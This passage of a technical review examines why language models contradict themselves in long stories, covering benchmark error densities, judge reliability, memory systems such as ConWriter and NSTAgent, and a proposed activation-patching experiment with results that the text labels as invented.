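This would raise GPT-5's density from 0.113 to 0.18, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.520 to 0.84 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.537 to 0.86. The order of the models would stay the same.

However, the precision probably does not carry over. The test stories had an average of five planted errors each, so the checker had many real errors to find. Its 72 wrong reports average 0.36 per story, which is almost equal to the total it reported for Claude's stories (0.37) and four times the total for GPT-5's (0.09). GPT-5's stories must therefore have triggered fewer false alarms than the test stories, perhaps because some of the 72 were real errors that nobody had planted. But when a story has few real errors, even a low rate of false alarms could account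 for a large share of the reports. The true densities could be higher or lower than the published ones.

### Scores from newer models and other judges

Later studies, including *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), have used the benchmark's prompts with newer models and different judges. Both of these papers present writing systems, and the table gives their scores for models writing without those systems.

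| Study | Writer | Judge | Stories | Error density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Guo and colleagues | GPT-5-Reasoning | o4-mini | 1,990 | 0.11 |
| Li, Yang and colleagues | GPT-5 | o4-mini | 20 | 0.20 |
| *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 0.20 |
| Wan and Chen | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 5.43 |
| Li, Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | o4-mini | 20 | 0.66 |
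| Wan and Chen | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 6.23 |

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the density of contradictions differs by a factor of nine between two studies of stories of about 10,000 to 12,000 words. The judge's instructions matter as well as its identity, which can't fully explain the difference because DeepSeek-V4-Pro also produced the score of 0.20 for GPT-5. Wan and Chen tell the judge which chapters to examine. On 20 stories, marking every chapter nearly tripled the number of reports compared with marking none. When the researchers checked the reports by hand, they found that precision barely changed, while the share of confirmed errors that the judge found rose from 38 to 91 percent. Lower scores elsewhere may therefore mean that the judge missed most of the errors.

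Wan and Chen's judge also raises false alarms. To test it, they inserted pairs of statements into finished stories, some contradictory and some consistent. The judge found all 120 contradictory pairs, even when about 100,000 words separated the two statements, but it also reported 6 of the 24 consistent pairs as contradictions of the kind being tested. It assigned each real contradiction to about four subtypes on average, so a count of subtypes still counts the same contradiction several times. The planted contradictions were blatant, and recall for subtler errors may be much lower.

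Other studies vary the prompts and the judge. *MUSE* (2026), for example, uses 38 of the prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Scores are therefore only comparable within a study. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### Twists, lies and unreliable narrators

Some contradictions are deliberate. If Ruth tells Daniel that she lost the key in the lake, her statement may contradict the narration because she is lying. A narrator may lie too, and a twist may reveal that an earlier chapter was a dream. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their checker does not distinguish such cases from mistakes.

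A twist that the story explains is not a contradiction, but a checker that compares two passages at a time can miss an explanation in a third. An unreliable narrator is harder to handle, because readers may never learn which version is true. A carefully constructed story that deliberately contradicts itself for readers to notice could then have the highest density of contradictions.

It can be difficult to tell whether a contradiction is a mistake or part of the plot. One of the benchmark's prompts, for example, describes a videotape that implants false childhood memories in anyone born after 1990. In one resulting story of 100,000 words, Wan and Chen's judge reported 25 contradictions in the last four chapters, mostly about birth dates, ages and personal histories. Any of these could be an effect of the tape. Wan and Chen could trace several to the writing system, which had changed the dates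 when it summarised earlier chapters, but a reader without access to the summaries would have had to guess the cause.

Instructions to the judge can exclude some of these cases. When Wan and Chen trained a small model to write more consistently, they told the judge scoring its chapters not to penalise quoted lies, disputed testimony, dreams or figurative language. Nobody has measured how many of the errors reported on the benchmark are intentional.

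### How much of a story's quality is consistency

A low error density would matter less if readers cared little about contradictions. De Langis and colleagues had six models rate stories for quality and coherence. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.33, so each accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in the other. Adding a contradiction lowered the average quality rating by at most 0.39 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

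These figures may understate the importance of consistency, because most of the models barely lowered their coherence ratings for contradictory stories, and a model that misses a contradiction can't lower its rating because of it. The figures also come from models, and human readers may weigh contradictions differently.

In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, readers found nearly the same density of errors in stories written with the paper's memory system, NarraWorld, as in stories by a model that was given all the earlier text (0.095 and 0.096). In a separate set of stories of at least 40,000 words, readers rated the overall quality of the NarraWorld stories higher, at 84.5 out of 100 compared with 80.1. These results suggest that equally consistent systems can differ in quality, but they come from different stories, so they don't establish how much consistency contributes to quality. Testing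 that would require the same readers to rate stories that differ only in their contradictions.

Wan and Chen's results also suggest that contradiction density and rated writing quality can vary separately. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote with a running summary, the density of individual contradictions was 29 percent higher at 100,000 words than at 10,000, but the judge's rating of writing quality stayed at about 9 out of 10. The judge may have been too lenient for contradictions to affect the rating, since nearly all the stories in this comparison scored close to 9.

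### Keeping a written record of the story

When a model loses track of facts, one remedy is to keep a record of them for it. The 2017 model by Ji and colleagues kept a separate vector for each entity, and PlotMachines, built by Hannah Rashkin and colleagues in 2020, tracked the state of the plot while writing from an outline. Recent systems keep the record as text outside the model and include the relevant parts in the prompt.

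ConWriter, the system that Li, Yang and colleagues built, keeps two records. The static one holds what should never change, including the premise, the rules of the world and attributes such as Ruth's green eyes. The dynamic one holds events, relationships, times, unresolved matters and the current state of each entity, such as the location of the key. For the scene in which Ruth moves the key, the system would work roughly as follows:

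1. It retrieves the parts of both records that concern Ruth, Daniel and the key.
2. It sets three kinds of conditions. Before the scene, the key must be in the teapot and Daniel in bed. Afterwards, the key must be in the coat. During the scene, Daniel must not learn about the move.
3. The language model writes a draft.
4. The system counts violations, V = V_before + V_after + V_forbidden + V_other, where the last term covers broader problems of timeline, character, fact, common sense and style. It accepts the draft only if V is zero.
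5. If V is above zero, the model rewrites the sentences at fault and the system checks them again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Sentences that the model wrote with high uncertainty get priority.
6. Only an accepted scene changes the dynamic record.

When the model writes a later scene, it can then use a record that the key is in the coat, instead of having to choose between an old sentence and a newer one.

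Li, Yang and colleagues tested ConWriter on 20 of the benchmark's prompts, with minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. The table compares the error density of three models writing alone and with ConWriter.

| Model | 3,000 words | 6,000 words | 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 → 0.04 | 0.41 → 0.07 | 0.33 → 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 → 0.13 | 0.64 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.33 |
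| GPT-5.4-nano | 0 → 0 | 0.25 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.03 |

Some of the large reductions in error density rest on very few errors. The 79 percent reduction for Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words works out to one error in a story of about 3,000 words without ConWriter and one in a story of about 14,000 words with it, so the density fell only because the story was longer. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 12,000 words is more solid, because the stories were about equally long and the number of errors fell from about 16 to 8. ConWriter also checks for much the same categories of error as the benchmark, which may improve its score more than it improves the stories for a reader.

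The researchers also tested the system with parts removed, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and stories of 3,000 words. The density rose from 0.13 to 0.75 without the dynamic record, to 0.68 without the checks on each scene, and to 0.55 without the monitoring of uncertainty. The dynamic record seems to matter most, but with 20 stories the differences between the three are uncertain.

All this checking uses many more tokens. On a sample of five prompts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used about eight times as many tokens with ConWriter as without it, and GPT-5.4-nano about thirteen times as many. GPT-5 could not reliably finish the longer stories. After repeated corrections, it either left the errors or fixed them and missed the required length.

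### Records compared with summaries and with the full text

Wan and Chen ran a larger test of a simpler record. Their system, NSTAgent, keeps a description of each character, a list of past events, and a list of things that still have to happen, such as a promised confrontation. After each chapter, the model replaces the descriptions of characters who have changed and updates both lists. It can also search and reread earlier chapters. The comparison system follows the same outline but relies on a summary that the model rewrites after every chapter. The table gives individual contradictions per 10,000 words, not subtypes.

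| Story length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

At 100,000 words, the record reduced contradictions by 39 percent for one model and 23 percent for the other. At 10,000 words, it made no significant difference for GPT-5.6 Luna, perhaps because a summary can hold most of the important details of a story that short. These comparisons use 100 prompts, or 50 for the longest stories, so a single error affects them much less than it affects the ConWriter results.

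How much the record helped with details about characters depended on the model. In DeepSeek's longest stories, it halved errors in characters' appearance and memory and cut naming errors from 0.75 to 0.19 per 10,000 words. In Luna's, memory errors fell by more than a third, but appearance and naming errors stayed the same.

Looking up the original wording helped at least as much as the record itself. When Wan and Chen removed the record from DeepSeek's 20,000-word stories but still let the model search earlier chapters, the density rose from 8.4 to 9.4. When they kept the record but removed the ability to search, reread and correct chapters, it rose to 9.8.

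A record can also preserve a mistake. In one of Luna's stories, the priest's superior is Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Bishop Haldane from the fifth chapter on. Wan and Chen use this case to show that a system that reliably repeats correct facts will also reliably repeat wrong ones. Their judge reported 15 contradictions in that story, compared with 6 in the version written from a summary.

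NarraWorld tracks what each character knows by storing characters' beliefs separately from the facts of the story's world, so it could record both that the key is in Ruth's coat and that Daniel believes it is still in the teapot. On 200 stories, its error density was 0.185, compared with 0.385 to 1.215 for other memory systems, most of which were not designed for fiction. A model given the full text scored 0.200, and human readers found no real difference between it and NarraWorld. When a story fits in the context window, a good record may therefore improve consistency little compared with giving the model the full text.

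## What the mechanisms predict about contradictions in long stories

A model sometimes contradicts its own story even when the whole story is in its context window. The mechanisms described so far suggest how that could happen, but researchers found them in tests with lists, boxes and very short scenes. No published study seems to have followed binding or tracking inside a model while it writes a long story, although two come close.

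Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, found internal features that become more active the more story-like a text is, meaning that it has prominent characters, a clear sequence of events and a vivid world. They disabled those features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and gave the models prompts such as "Write a story about a teacher." This made the output less story-like, and more so than disabling the same number of random features. The result shows that researchers can intervene on a model during free writing, but Liu and colleagues did not check whether the teacher kept the same name.

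Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, looked at attention in their company's model, which writes a detailed plan and then a book. Across 128 books, about half of the attention stayed within the current chapter, and the rest went to the plan and earlier text. Early and late layers attended more to the plan, and middle layers more to the chapter. These results show which text the attention heads could have taken information from, but not what information they took. The researchers also did not compare passages that contradict the story with passages that don't.

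At present, the only way to connect research on entity-tracking mechanisms with research on story consistency is to predict what mistakes each mechanism would cause in fiction and look for them in the published error counts.

### Four predicted mistakes

The last column of the table shows where each mistake would fall on ConStory-Bench, the benchmark by Li and colleagues.

| Finding in short texts | Predicted mistake in a story | Error subtype |
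|---|---|---|
| Retrieval by order is vague in the middle of a long list | The sixth of twelve wedding guests later has the seventh guest's red beard | Appearance |
| A removal tag marks an object as gone everywhere | A knight loses a sword and finds it again, but later has no sword | No clear match |
| The tag does not separate two objects with the same name | Two sisters have identical rings, and when one sells hers, the other's disappears too | No clear match |
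| Belief tracking becomes unreliable with three characters who see different things | A guest who was outside knows what the others said indoors | Knowledge |

Published results fit the first prediction only loosely. Factual details were the largest category of error for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in Drożdż and Heilbron's short stories, models made more mistakes when there were more objects and places to track. Knowing where a wrong detail came from would test the prediction better. If the positional mechanism caused the error, the red beard should belong to a guest who entered the story at about the same time as the character wrongly given it. Li and colleagues do not report where wrong details came from or how many errors fall into each subtype.

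Dorian's blue eyes are later described as emerald, like his twin's, and this contradiction shows why the source of an error matters. The model may have confused two similar characters, or it may have kept them apart but followed the convention that twins in fiction look alike.

The lost sword is harder to find by counting errors, because a removal tag makes the model less likely to mention the object. Leaving out an object is a mistake in the boxes task, where the model has to list everything in the box, but a novel can leave a sword unmentioned for fifty pages without contradicting anything. The omission becomes a contradiction only if the text denies that the knight has the sword. The benchmark counts abandoned plot elements, but a forgotten sword could just as well result from poor planning. The prediction also applies mainly to weaker models, since Llama 3.1 70B almost never made this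 mistake in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*.

The mistake with the rings should be more common in strong models, because the same model still removed the wrong one of two identical objects fairly often. The published counts can't confirm this either, because the checker is a language model and might also treat the two rings as one. It could then miss the mistake, or report a contradiction in a correct story when the second sister is still wearing her ring. Writers can make the rings easier to tell apart by describing them differently, for example by calling one "her mother's ring".

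The benchmark provides little evidence for or against the prediction about knowledge. Characterization errors, which include knowledge errors, make up only about 5 percent of the total for GPT-5 and 4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the checker's instructions mostly concern a character's education, culture and era. They cover medieval characters who use modern concepts, for example, but not who was in the room. A checker that followed them closely could easily miss Daniel's question about the price of the boathouse. Zhang's role-playing scenes tested for this kind of leak directly. It occurred often in open models but hardly ever in GPT-6 Sol, which fits the prediction.

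In the 20-step stories of *When Stories Evolve*, conflicts over identity and relationships tended to appear early, while conflicts over a character's current state more often came later. This order is only weak evidence that models confuse old values with new ones. Such confusion would produce it, because old values accumulate, but so would other causes, because a character's state has to change a few times before any writer can get its history wrong.

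### The position of the two passages

Position seems to offer a better test, because the retrieval experiments show which facts are hard to find. Those experiments concern only where the fact appears in the text, while the benchmark also records where the model wrote the contradiction. Both positions need a baseline for comparison.

Suppose that position had no influence, so that each contradiction consisted of two passages at random points in the story. The earlier passage lies beyond a point x only if both passages do, which has a probability of (1 − x)². Its average position is therefore

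∫ (1 − x)² dx from 0 to 1 = 1/3

If two contradictory passages were placed independently and uniformly at random in a story, the earlier one would fall a third of the way through on average, and the later one two thirds. So if the facts that a story later contradicts appear a third of the way through on average, that is not evidence that models forget beginnings.

The published averages need a correction before we can compare them with this baseline. For most subtypes, the average gap is clearly larger than the difference between the two average positions. This can only happen if the checker sometimes labels the later passage as the fact and the earlier one as the contradiction. The gap is the same in either order, so it lets us recover the averages for the passages in the order in which they appear:

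earlier passage = (fact + contradiction − gap) / 2

later passage = (fact + contradiction + gap) / 2

The table gives the results as percentages of the story. The last column is the earlier position divided by the later one, which estimates how far into the existing text the earlier passage was when the later passage was written.

| Subtype | Earlier passage | Later passage | Earlier as a share of later |
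|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 14 | 45 | 32% |
| Dates | 21 | 51 | 41% |
| Memory | 17 | 43 | 41% |
| Names | 16 | 40 | 41% |
| Quantities | 20 | 44 | 46% |
| Core rules | 20 | 43 | 46% |
| Two random points | 33 | 67 | 50% |

The last column matters most for retrieval, but its averages cannot show whether facts in the middle are hardest to retrieve. "The middle" here means the middle of the text so far, because a model can only retrieve from what has already been written. Most of the shares are not far from 50 percent, which is the average to expect whether the facts cluster in the middle, spread evenly over the text so far, or cluster at its two ends. Shares somewhat below 50 percent are also to be expected without any failure of memory, because stories usually introduce their characters and setting early.

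Even with the correction, the later passage appears, on average, only 40 to 51 percent of the way through the story. Taken at face value, this conflicts with the idea that retrieval gets harder as competing facts accumulate.

The checker may instead be missing later errors. *When Stories Evolve* gives some reason to suspect this, because its judges check each step separately. Of the contradictions they found by step 20, 37 percent came after step 10 in stories by Qwen models and 56 percent in stories by frontier models. At a constant rate, 50 percent would come after step 10, so the frontier models' contradictions were not concentrated in the first half.

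The benchmark's averages also weight eight models equally, regardless of how many errors each made. GPT-5's rate of world-building errors works out to about five in all 1,990 stories, and its average positions for geography and core rules are calculated from those few errors. Leaving GPT-5 out changes the average position of the later passage for dates from 51 to 44 percent.

### Other explanations for the same mistakes

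A model can also contradict a story when tracking works, possibly because its general knowledge overrides the story's details. For example, it might change Ruth's eyes to brown because brown eyes are common. De Langis and colleagues suspected that models rely on such knowledge, because the models they tested seemed more sensitive to violations of a story's setting than of a character's traits, though the evidence for that difference was weak.

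*From Architecture to Output* (2026) counts against this explanation. The paper tested models on texts that contained a planted falsehood. Every model with attention and at least 410 million parameters repeated the falsehood in at least 94.6 percent of the 31-line texts. Even when the models had learned the true fact, they repeated the falsehood at least 93.5 percent of the time. General knowledge therefore rarely overrides a statement in a short text when a model answers a question about that statement.

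When a model fails to retrieve the statement of Ruth's eye colour, it might still fall back on general knowledge. The wrong colour would then tend to be a common one, whereas a positional error would give her another character's colour. Some mistakes contradict general knowledge, as in one of the printed examples, where a lady in nineteenth-century London sends a message from her iPhone.

Random sampling is another possible cause, since a program can pick "brown" even if the model gives "green" the higher probability. Common settings limit this risk. To measure uncertainty, Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which makes probable tokens more probable, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their probabilities to add up to at least 95 percent. If the model gives "green" 90 percent and "brown" 10 percent, the temperature changes this to about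 96 and 4 percent, and top-p then removes "brown". If the model starts at 80 and 20 percent, "brown" remains possible, with a chance of about 12 percent. With these settings, sampling can produce the wrong colour only if the model already gave it a substantial probability.

The same measurements show little sign that unlucky word choices cause the errors. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the chosen tokens had an average probability of 65 percent in erroneous passages and 69 percent across the whole text. But a single improbable word would barely change such an average. A word chosen by chance can also look harmless and still lead to a contradiction. After "Ruth had the same", for example, a natural continuation is "eyes as her brother", which contradicts the opening line without naming a colour.

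Even a model that remembers everything it has written may have to contradict itself if it planned the story poorly. If it starts a murder mystery without choosing the murderer, it may reach the last chapter with an alibi for every suspect and have to break one. Wan and Chen provide some indirect evidence. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 10,000 words in one go, with access to all its earlier text but no separate outline, it produced 9.3 contradictions per 10,000 words. When it followed an outline and saw only a summary of earlier chapters, it produced 9.2. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 8.0 and 6.7. Access to the exact earlier wording gave no advantage over an outline and a summary, but the two methods differ in several ways, so we can't tell how much planning contributed.

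A plan also helps only if the model follows it. In the books that Zierstek and colleagues analysed, the score for how closely a chapter followed its plan fell from 73 percent in the first chapter to 51 percent in the last. A chapter can depart from its plan without contradicting the story. In *When Stories Evolve*, several agents propose and plan events before another agent narrates them. Some contradictions repeated something from a proposal or plan, but most had no clear match in either.

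Different errors may have different causes. Removing the record from Wan and Chen's system mainly increased timeline errors and unfinished plot threads, which suggests a problem with keeping track of the plot as a whole. Removing the tools for rereading and correcting earlier chapters mainly increased errors in factual details and timelines, which suggests a problem with retrieving exact details.

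Finally, a contradiction may occur because the model never retrieved the relevant fact. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) uses short stories that fit this explanation. In one, the first sentence says that Jack has been bald for ten years, and the following sentences avoid the subject. Suppose the model then writes "Jack ran a comb through his". The most likely next word is "hair", and nothing in the sentence prompts the model to retrieve the fact that Jack is bald. The mechanism that links Jack to "bald" could be working correctly and still have no effect on the choice of this word.

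Zhang's scenes are the best evidence for this explanation, because most of those models used speech even though they could identify that the character had not understood it.

### How the experiments differ from free writing

Nearly all tracking experiments end with a question or an unfinished sentence that identifies the fact the model needs. This cue seems to matter, since Oh and Demberg found that models worked out the result of a swap mainly when they had to answer, and that probes could read the contents of a box much better after the question than before it. A model writing a novel often has no such cue, so it may retrieve facts less reliably than models do in the experiments.

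The topic of a sentence may sometimes provide a cue. In one chapter that Zierstek and colleagues examined, attention to the plan's section on world rules rose where the text discussed factions and alliances, which that section covers. If topics work as cues in general, a model should recall that Jack is bald more reliably in a scene at the barber's than in one where he gets ready for work. The chapter is only one example, however, and the researchers did not test whether the attention affected the text.

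Free writing is easier than answering questions in another respect, because a model can avoid a fact that it cannot retrieve. A model asked about the colour of Ruth's eyes has to name one, but in a story it can write that she looked up without mentioning their colour. An error rate on questions therefore does not translate directly into contradictions per 10,000 words.

The facts in the experiments are also usually single words, such as "coffee" or "Thailand", while a contradiction in a story can depend on several details. In another error that Li and colleagues print, a box of books is labeled "Donations - 1983", but Caroline recalls that her grandmother gave the books away when Caroline was in middle school, in the late 1970s. To avoid this mistake, the model has to combine the label with Caroline's age and the story's calendar. An order ID or a pointer could help it find each piece, but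 no single word in the text contains the answer.

Finally, researchers have mapped these mechanisms mostly in open models from 2023 and 2024, which are smaller and weaker than the models that write best in 2026. The results for the sword and the ring show that one failure can almost disappear in a larger model while a related one remains, so it would be wrong to assume that the newest models have all of these weaknesses or none. Few of the models studied for these mechanisms also appear in the studies that counted errors in stories. ConStory-Bench includes an Nvidia model based on Llama 3.1, a family in which researchers have found lookbacks, but that model's stories averaged only 1,224 words.

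The longest stories are not a good test of these mechanisms, even though they contain the most contradictions. If Ruth's eyes change colour after 80,000 words of a story written by Wan and Chen's summary-based system, the cause cannot be that attention heads failed to retrieve the original description, because it was not in the prompt.

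## How to test whether a tracking mechanism causes a contradiction

To test whether a failed retrieval makes a model contradict itself, researchers need a story that fits in the context window and contains a late sentence that depends on an early fact. The design below uses a 6,000-word story about Ruth and Daniel. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, and the results given here are invented.

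Qwen3-32B would be a suitable model because it is open and Li and colleagues have measured how often its stories contain errors. The binding experiments used other models, so researchers would first have to repeat the short tests on Qwen3-32B.

### Two stories and one deciding word

The original story begins, "Ruth has green eyes, and her brother Daniel has brown eyes." The paired version swaps the two colours, so Ruth has brown eyes. The rest of the text is identical and does not mention their eyes until a constable takes down Ruth's description near the end. The text stops after "The colour of her eyes was", so the next word has to name the colour.

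The paired story exchanges the two characters' eye colours, so both stories contain the same words and differ only in which person has which colour. The stories also line up token by token, so each vector in one has a counterpart in the other. If only Ruth's eye colour changed, the paired story would contain "brown" twice and "green" never, and a model could succeed by repeating the only colour available.

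The deciding token is "was", where the model computes scores (logits) for the next word. The measure is the difference between two of them:

D = logit("green") − logit("brown")

Each one-point increase in D multiplies the odds of "green" over "brown" by about 2.7, so at D = 3 "green" is 20 times as probable. D does not change if the model merely becomes more likely to write "an unusual green". But D means little when neither colour is a probable next word, so the researchers should also record the two words' combined probability.

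Suppose D is 3 in the original story and −2 in the paired one. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call such a change the total effect, because it results from replacing the whole input. A patch can then have a score relative to it:

share of total effect = (D_original − D_patched) / (D_original − D_paired)

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) use a similar ratio in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, but they compare the right answer with whichever alternative scores highest. In the story, the highest-scoring alternative could be "hazel" or "an", so a comparison between two fixed colours is easier to interpret.

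### Exchanging the binding markers

Patching Ruth's binding marker from the paired story into the original would probably have no effect. "Brown" in the paired story and "green" in the original are each the first colour mentioned, and each belongs to the first person. If markers follow order, the two words have the same marker.

The researchers therefore exchange markers within the original story, so that "green" gets Daniel's marker and "brown" gets Ruth's. They estimate the difference between the markers from other stories, as Feng and Steinhardt did with short texts, and add or subtract it at one middle layer. The model then recomputes everything that follows. If it relies on the markers, it should now give Ruth brown eyes. Exchanging the markers at the two names instead should have the same effect, and doing both should leave her eyes green.

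The table shows what a clear positive result might look like, averaged over many stories.

| Run (invented results) | D | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original story | 3.0 | 0% |
| Paired story | −2.0 | 100% |
| Whole vectors at both colours, copied from the paired story | −1.5 | 90% |
| Markers exchanged at the colours | −1.0 | 80% |
| Markers exchanged at the names | −0.5 | 70% |
| Markers exchanged at both | 2.5 | 10% |
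| Random vectors of the same length, at the colours | 2.9 | 2% |
| Markers exchanged between two other characters | 3.0 | 0% |

Copying the whole vectors does not reach 100 percent because earlier layers have passed some information to later tokens. The copy still measures how much of the effect passes through these two words at this layer, and the markers account for most of that. If the whole vectors had a large effect and the markers had none, the model would be storing the link in some other way, perhaps by direct binding.

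If the exchange failed at the names, the result would be harder to interpret, because the story mentions Ruth hundreds of times and the model may rely on a later mention. The researchers should therefore also try the exchange at every mention of the two names.

### Controls

Random vectors show how much any disturbance of the same size would change the answer, since even a random one may have some effect. When Liu and colleagues disabled story-related features in Gemma 2 2B, the score for how prominent the characters were fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale. Disabling the same number of random features lowered it by 0.36 points, averaged over ten random sets. Averaging over several random sets is sensible here too.

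A specific patch should leave facts about other characters unchanged. Suppose the story also gives aunt Joan grey hair and a neighbour red hair. Swapping Joan's and the neighbour's markers should leave Ruth's eyes green, and swapping Ruth's and Daniel's should leave Joan's hair grey. A patch that alters every description has damaged the text's bindings in general.

For the third control, the researchers restate the fact a paragraph before the constable's question, for example by mentioning that smoke has irritated Ruth's green eyes. The model can use this nearby mention, so patching the opening line should have much less effect. If the model still describes Ruth's eyes as brown, the patch has probably made it more likely to write "brown" regardless of the context.

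Finally, the patched model's prose has to stay fluent. The researchers let the patched model write another 200 words and measure their perplexity with the unpatched model. Readers who don't know which passages come from patched runs should also check the passages for fluency, because repetitive text can have low perplexity.

### Comparing consistent and contradictory continuations

In the tests so far, the model was right until someone interfered with it. Its markers could work exactly as described and still play no part in the mistakes it makes on its own, so the most important test starts from a contradiction that the model wrote without interference.

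Suppose a model, writing freely, gives Ruth brown eyes near the end of a story that earlier said they were green. The researchers return to a point 300 words before the mistake and have the model write 40 new continuations. Some keep her eyes green, and others repeat the mistake.

The researchers have to go back that far because two continuations have identical internal vectors until their words differ. If the continuations differed only in the colour, the signal before it would be equally strong in both, and the random choice of the next word would fully explain the difference. The vectors at the opening line are the same in all 40 continuations, so the comparison can detect a failure to retrieve the link but not a failure to store it. To look for storage failures, the researchers would compare the markers at the opening lines of stories the model keeps contradicting with those of other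 stories.

They also need to exclude errors caused by random sampling, which are those where D is positive just before the model writes "brown". Only errors with a negative D need another explanation.

The researchers then measure how strongly the vector points to Ruth rather than Daniel at the token before the colour. They set the scale so that 1 is typical of correct sentences about Ruth and −1 of correct sentences about Daniel. Suppose the signal averages 0.9 before "green" and 0.3 before the incorrect "brown". The weaker signal may not have caused the errors. For example, Daniel may have just entered the scene, which could both weaken the signal and make his eye colour more probable.

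To test whether the weak signal causes the error, researchers raise it to 0.9 in the contradictory continuations and see whether "green" becomes more probable than "brown". They have to patch the model before the layer where it retrieves the colour, because a later patch could supply the word "green" directly. As a check, they can take the replacement vector from a version of the story in which Ruth has blue eyes. If the model then writes "green", the vector must have pointed to her description in the original story, whereas "blue" would mean that the patch supplied the colour itself.

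### Patching during free generation

The closest published experiment uses short factual prompts. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) had the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B complete each of 61 prompts 20 times. For 27 of them, such as one that wrongly places the Amazon in Europe, the model gave at least two correct and at least two false completions. Akarlar then patched vectors between correct and false runs of the same prompt and let the model continue writing.

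At the best layer, a vector from a correct run corrected 33.3 percent of the false runs. A vector from a correct run on another prompt corrected 12.5 percent, as did a vector from another false run on the same prompt. Generating a new completion gave a correct one 10.4 percent of the time. A vector from a false run made up to 87.5 percent of the correct runs false.

Akarlar concludes that a model moves easily from a correct answer to a false one but has difficulty moving back. The claim that it moves easily to a false answer needs a better control, because random patches were used as a control only for corrections. New completions of these prompts were rarely correct, so almost any disturbance of a correct run might have made it false. For the same reason, making a consistent story contradictory would be weak evidence about what causes contradictions, and removing an existing contradiction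 is more informative.

The experiment also shows that results from small samples can be unreliable. Each condition had 24 trials, and the paper reports correction rates of 12.5, 29.2 and 33.3 percent for what appears to be the same patch at layer 20.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) confirms that a patch can affect text the model has yet to write. Models wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, and patching in vectors from another first line shifted them toward a different rhyme. The patch changed the target rhyme several words before the rhyming word, but that distance is tiny compared with those in a long story.

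In longer generated text, the relevant information may be spread over many tokens. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patched selected tokens in the prompt and written reasoning of two models. This had 2.3 to 8.1 times the effect of patching the same number of random tokens, but it reproduced only 16 and 19 percent of the difference in the models' outputs between two versions of a prompt.

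Dura and colleagues recorded the outputs of attention heads while a small model reasoned through an arithmetic problem, then inserted them into a run where the same model answered without reasoning. Inserting the output of a single head had no meaningful effect, but inserting the outputs of sets of heads did. Outputs from a different problem had a similar but weaker effect, so part of the effect was not specific to the problem. In the story experiment, inserting outputs from an unrelated story would reveal any similar general effect.

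These studies also had to align texts of different lengths. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* matched tokens by their position in the response, while Dura and colleagues patched at the fixed phrase "The answer is". Two continuations about Ruth may state her eye colour after different numbers of words, so the token before the colour is the natural place to align them. None of these studies measured contradictions in stories.

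### The share of errors explained

Suppose researchers have collected 100 contradictions in which the model favoured the wrong word. They call a signal weak if it is lower than in 95 percent of consistent continuations. For each contradiction, they try two patches, one that restores the signal and a control patch of the same size from an unrelated story.

| Signal before the error (invented results) | Errors | Removed by restoring the signal | Removed by the control patch |
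|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 40 | 7 |
| Normal | 40 | 6 | 5 |

Restoring the signal removes 46 errors, but it would be wrong to say that weak binding explains 46 percent. Six of them had a normal signal, so the patch probably overrode some other cause. The control patch also removed seven of the errors with a weak signal. This leaves

share explained = (40 − 7) / 100 = 33%

With 100 errors, the margin of error is about 10 to 12 percentage points, and with 25 errors it would be twice as large. The researchers should also report how many contradictions they set aside as bad luck. If they set aside 25 in addition to these 100, the mechanism would explain 33 of the 125 contradictions they found, or 26 percent.

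*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports the closest existing result. Erasing the removal tag repaired between 24 and 74 percent of the errors the tag was thought to cause. Those figures are for the layer that worked best in each case, and choosing a layer after seeing the results tends to exaggerate the effect. The story experiment should therefore choose its layer using one set of stories and count errors on another.

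### How many stories the test needs

Natural errors are rare. Li and colleagues' checker reported 0.120 factual errors per 10,000 words in stories by Qwen3-32B, which averaged 6,237 words. To collect 100, researchers would need

100 / 0.120 × 10,000 ≈ 8.3 million words

or some 1,300 stories. The benchmark's 2,000 stories by this model should already contain about 150 reported errors of this kind.

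Some of the reported errors will not be real. When Li and colleagues tested the checker on planted factual errors, 84.5 percent of its reports were correct. At that rate, finding 100 real errors would require 118 reports, or nearly 1,600 stories. Many of the real errors would still be unusable because no single word decides whether there is a contradiction, as when a date conflicts with someone's age. If one in three were suitable, the researchers would need about 4,700 stories, or nearly 30 million words, to get 100 of them. The 40 new continuations for each error would add only 1.2 million words.

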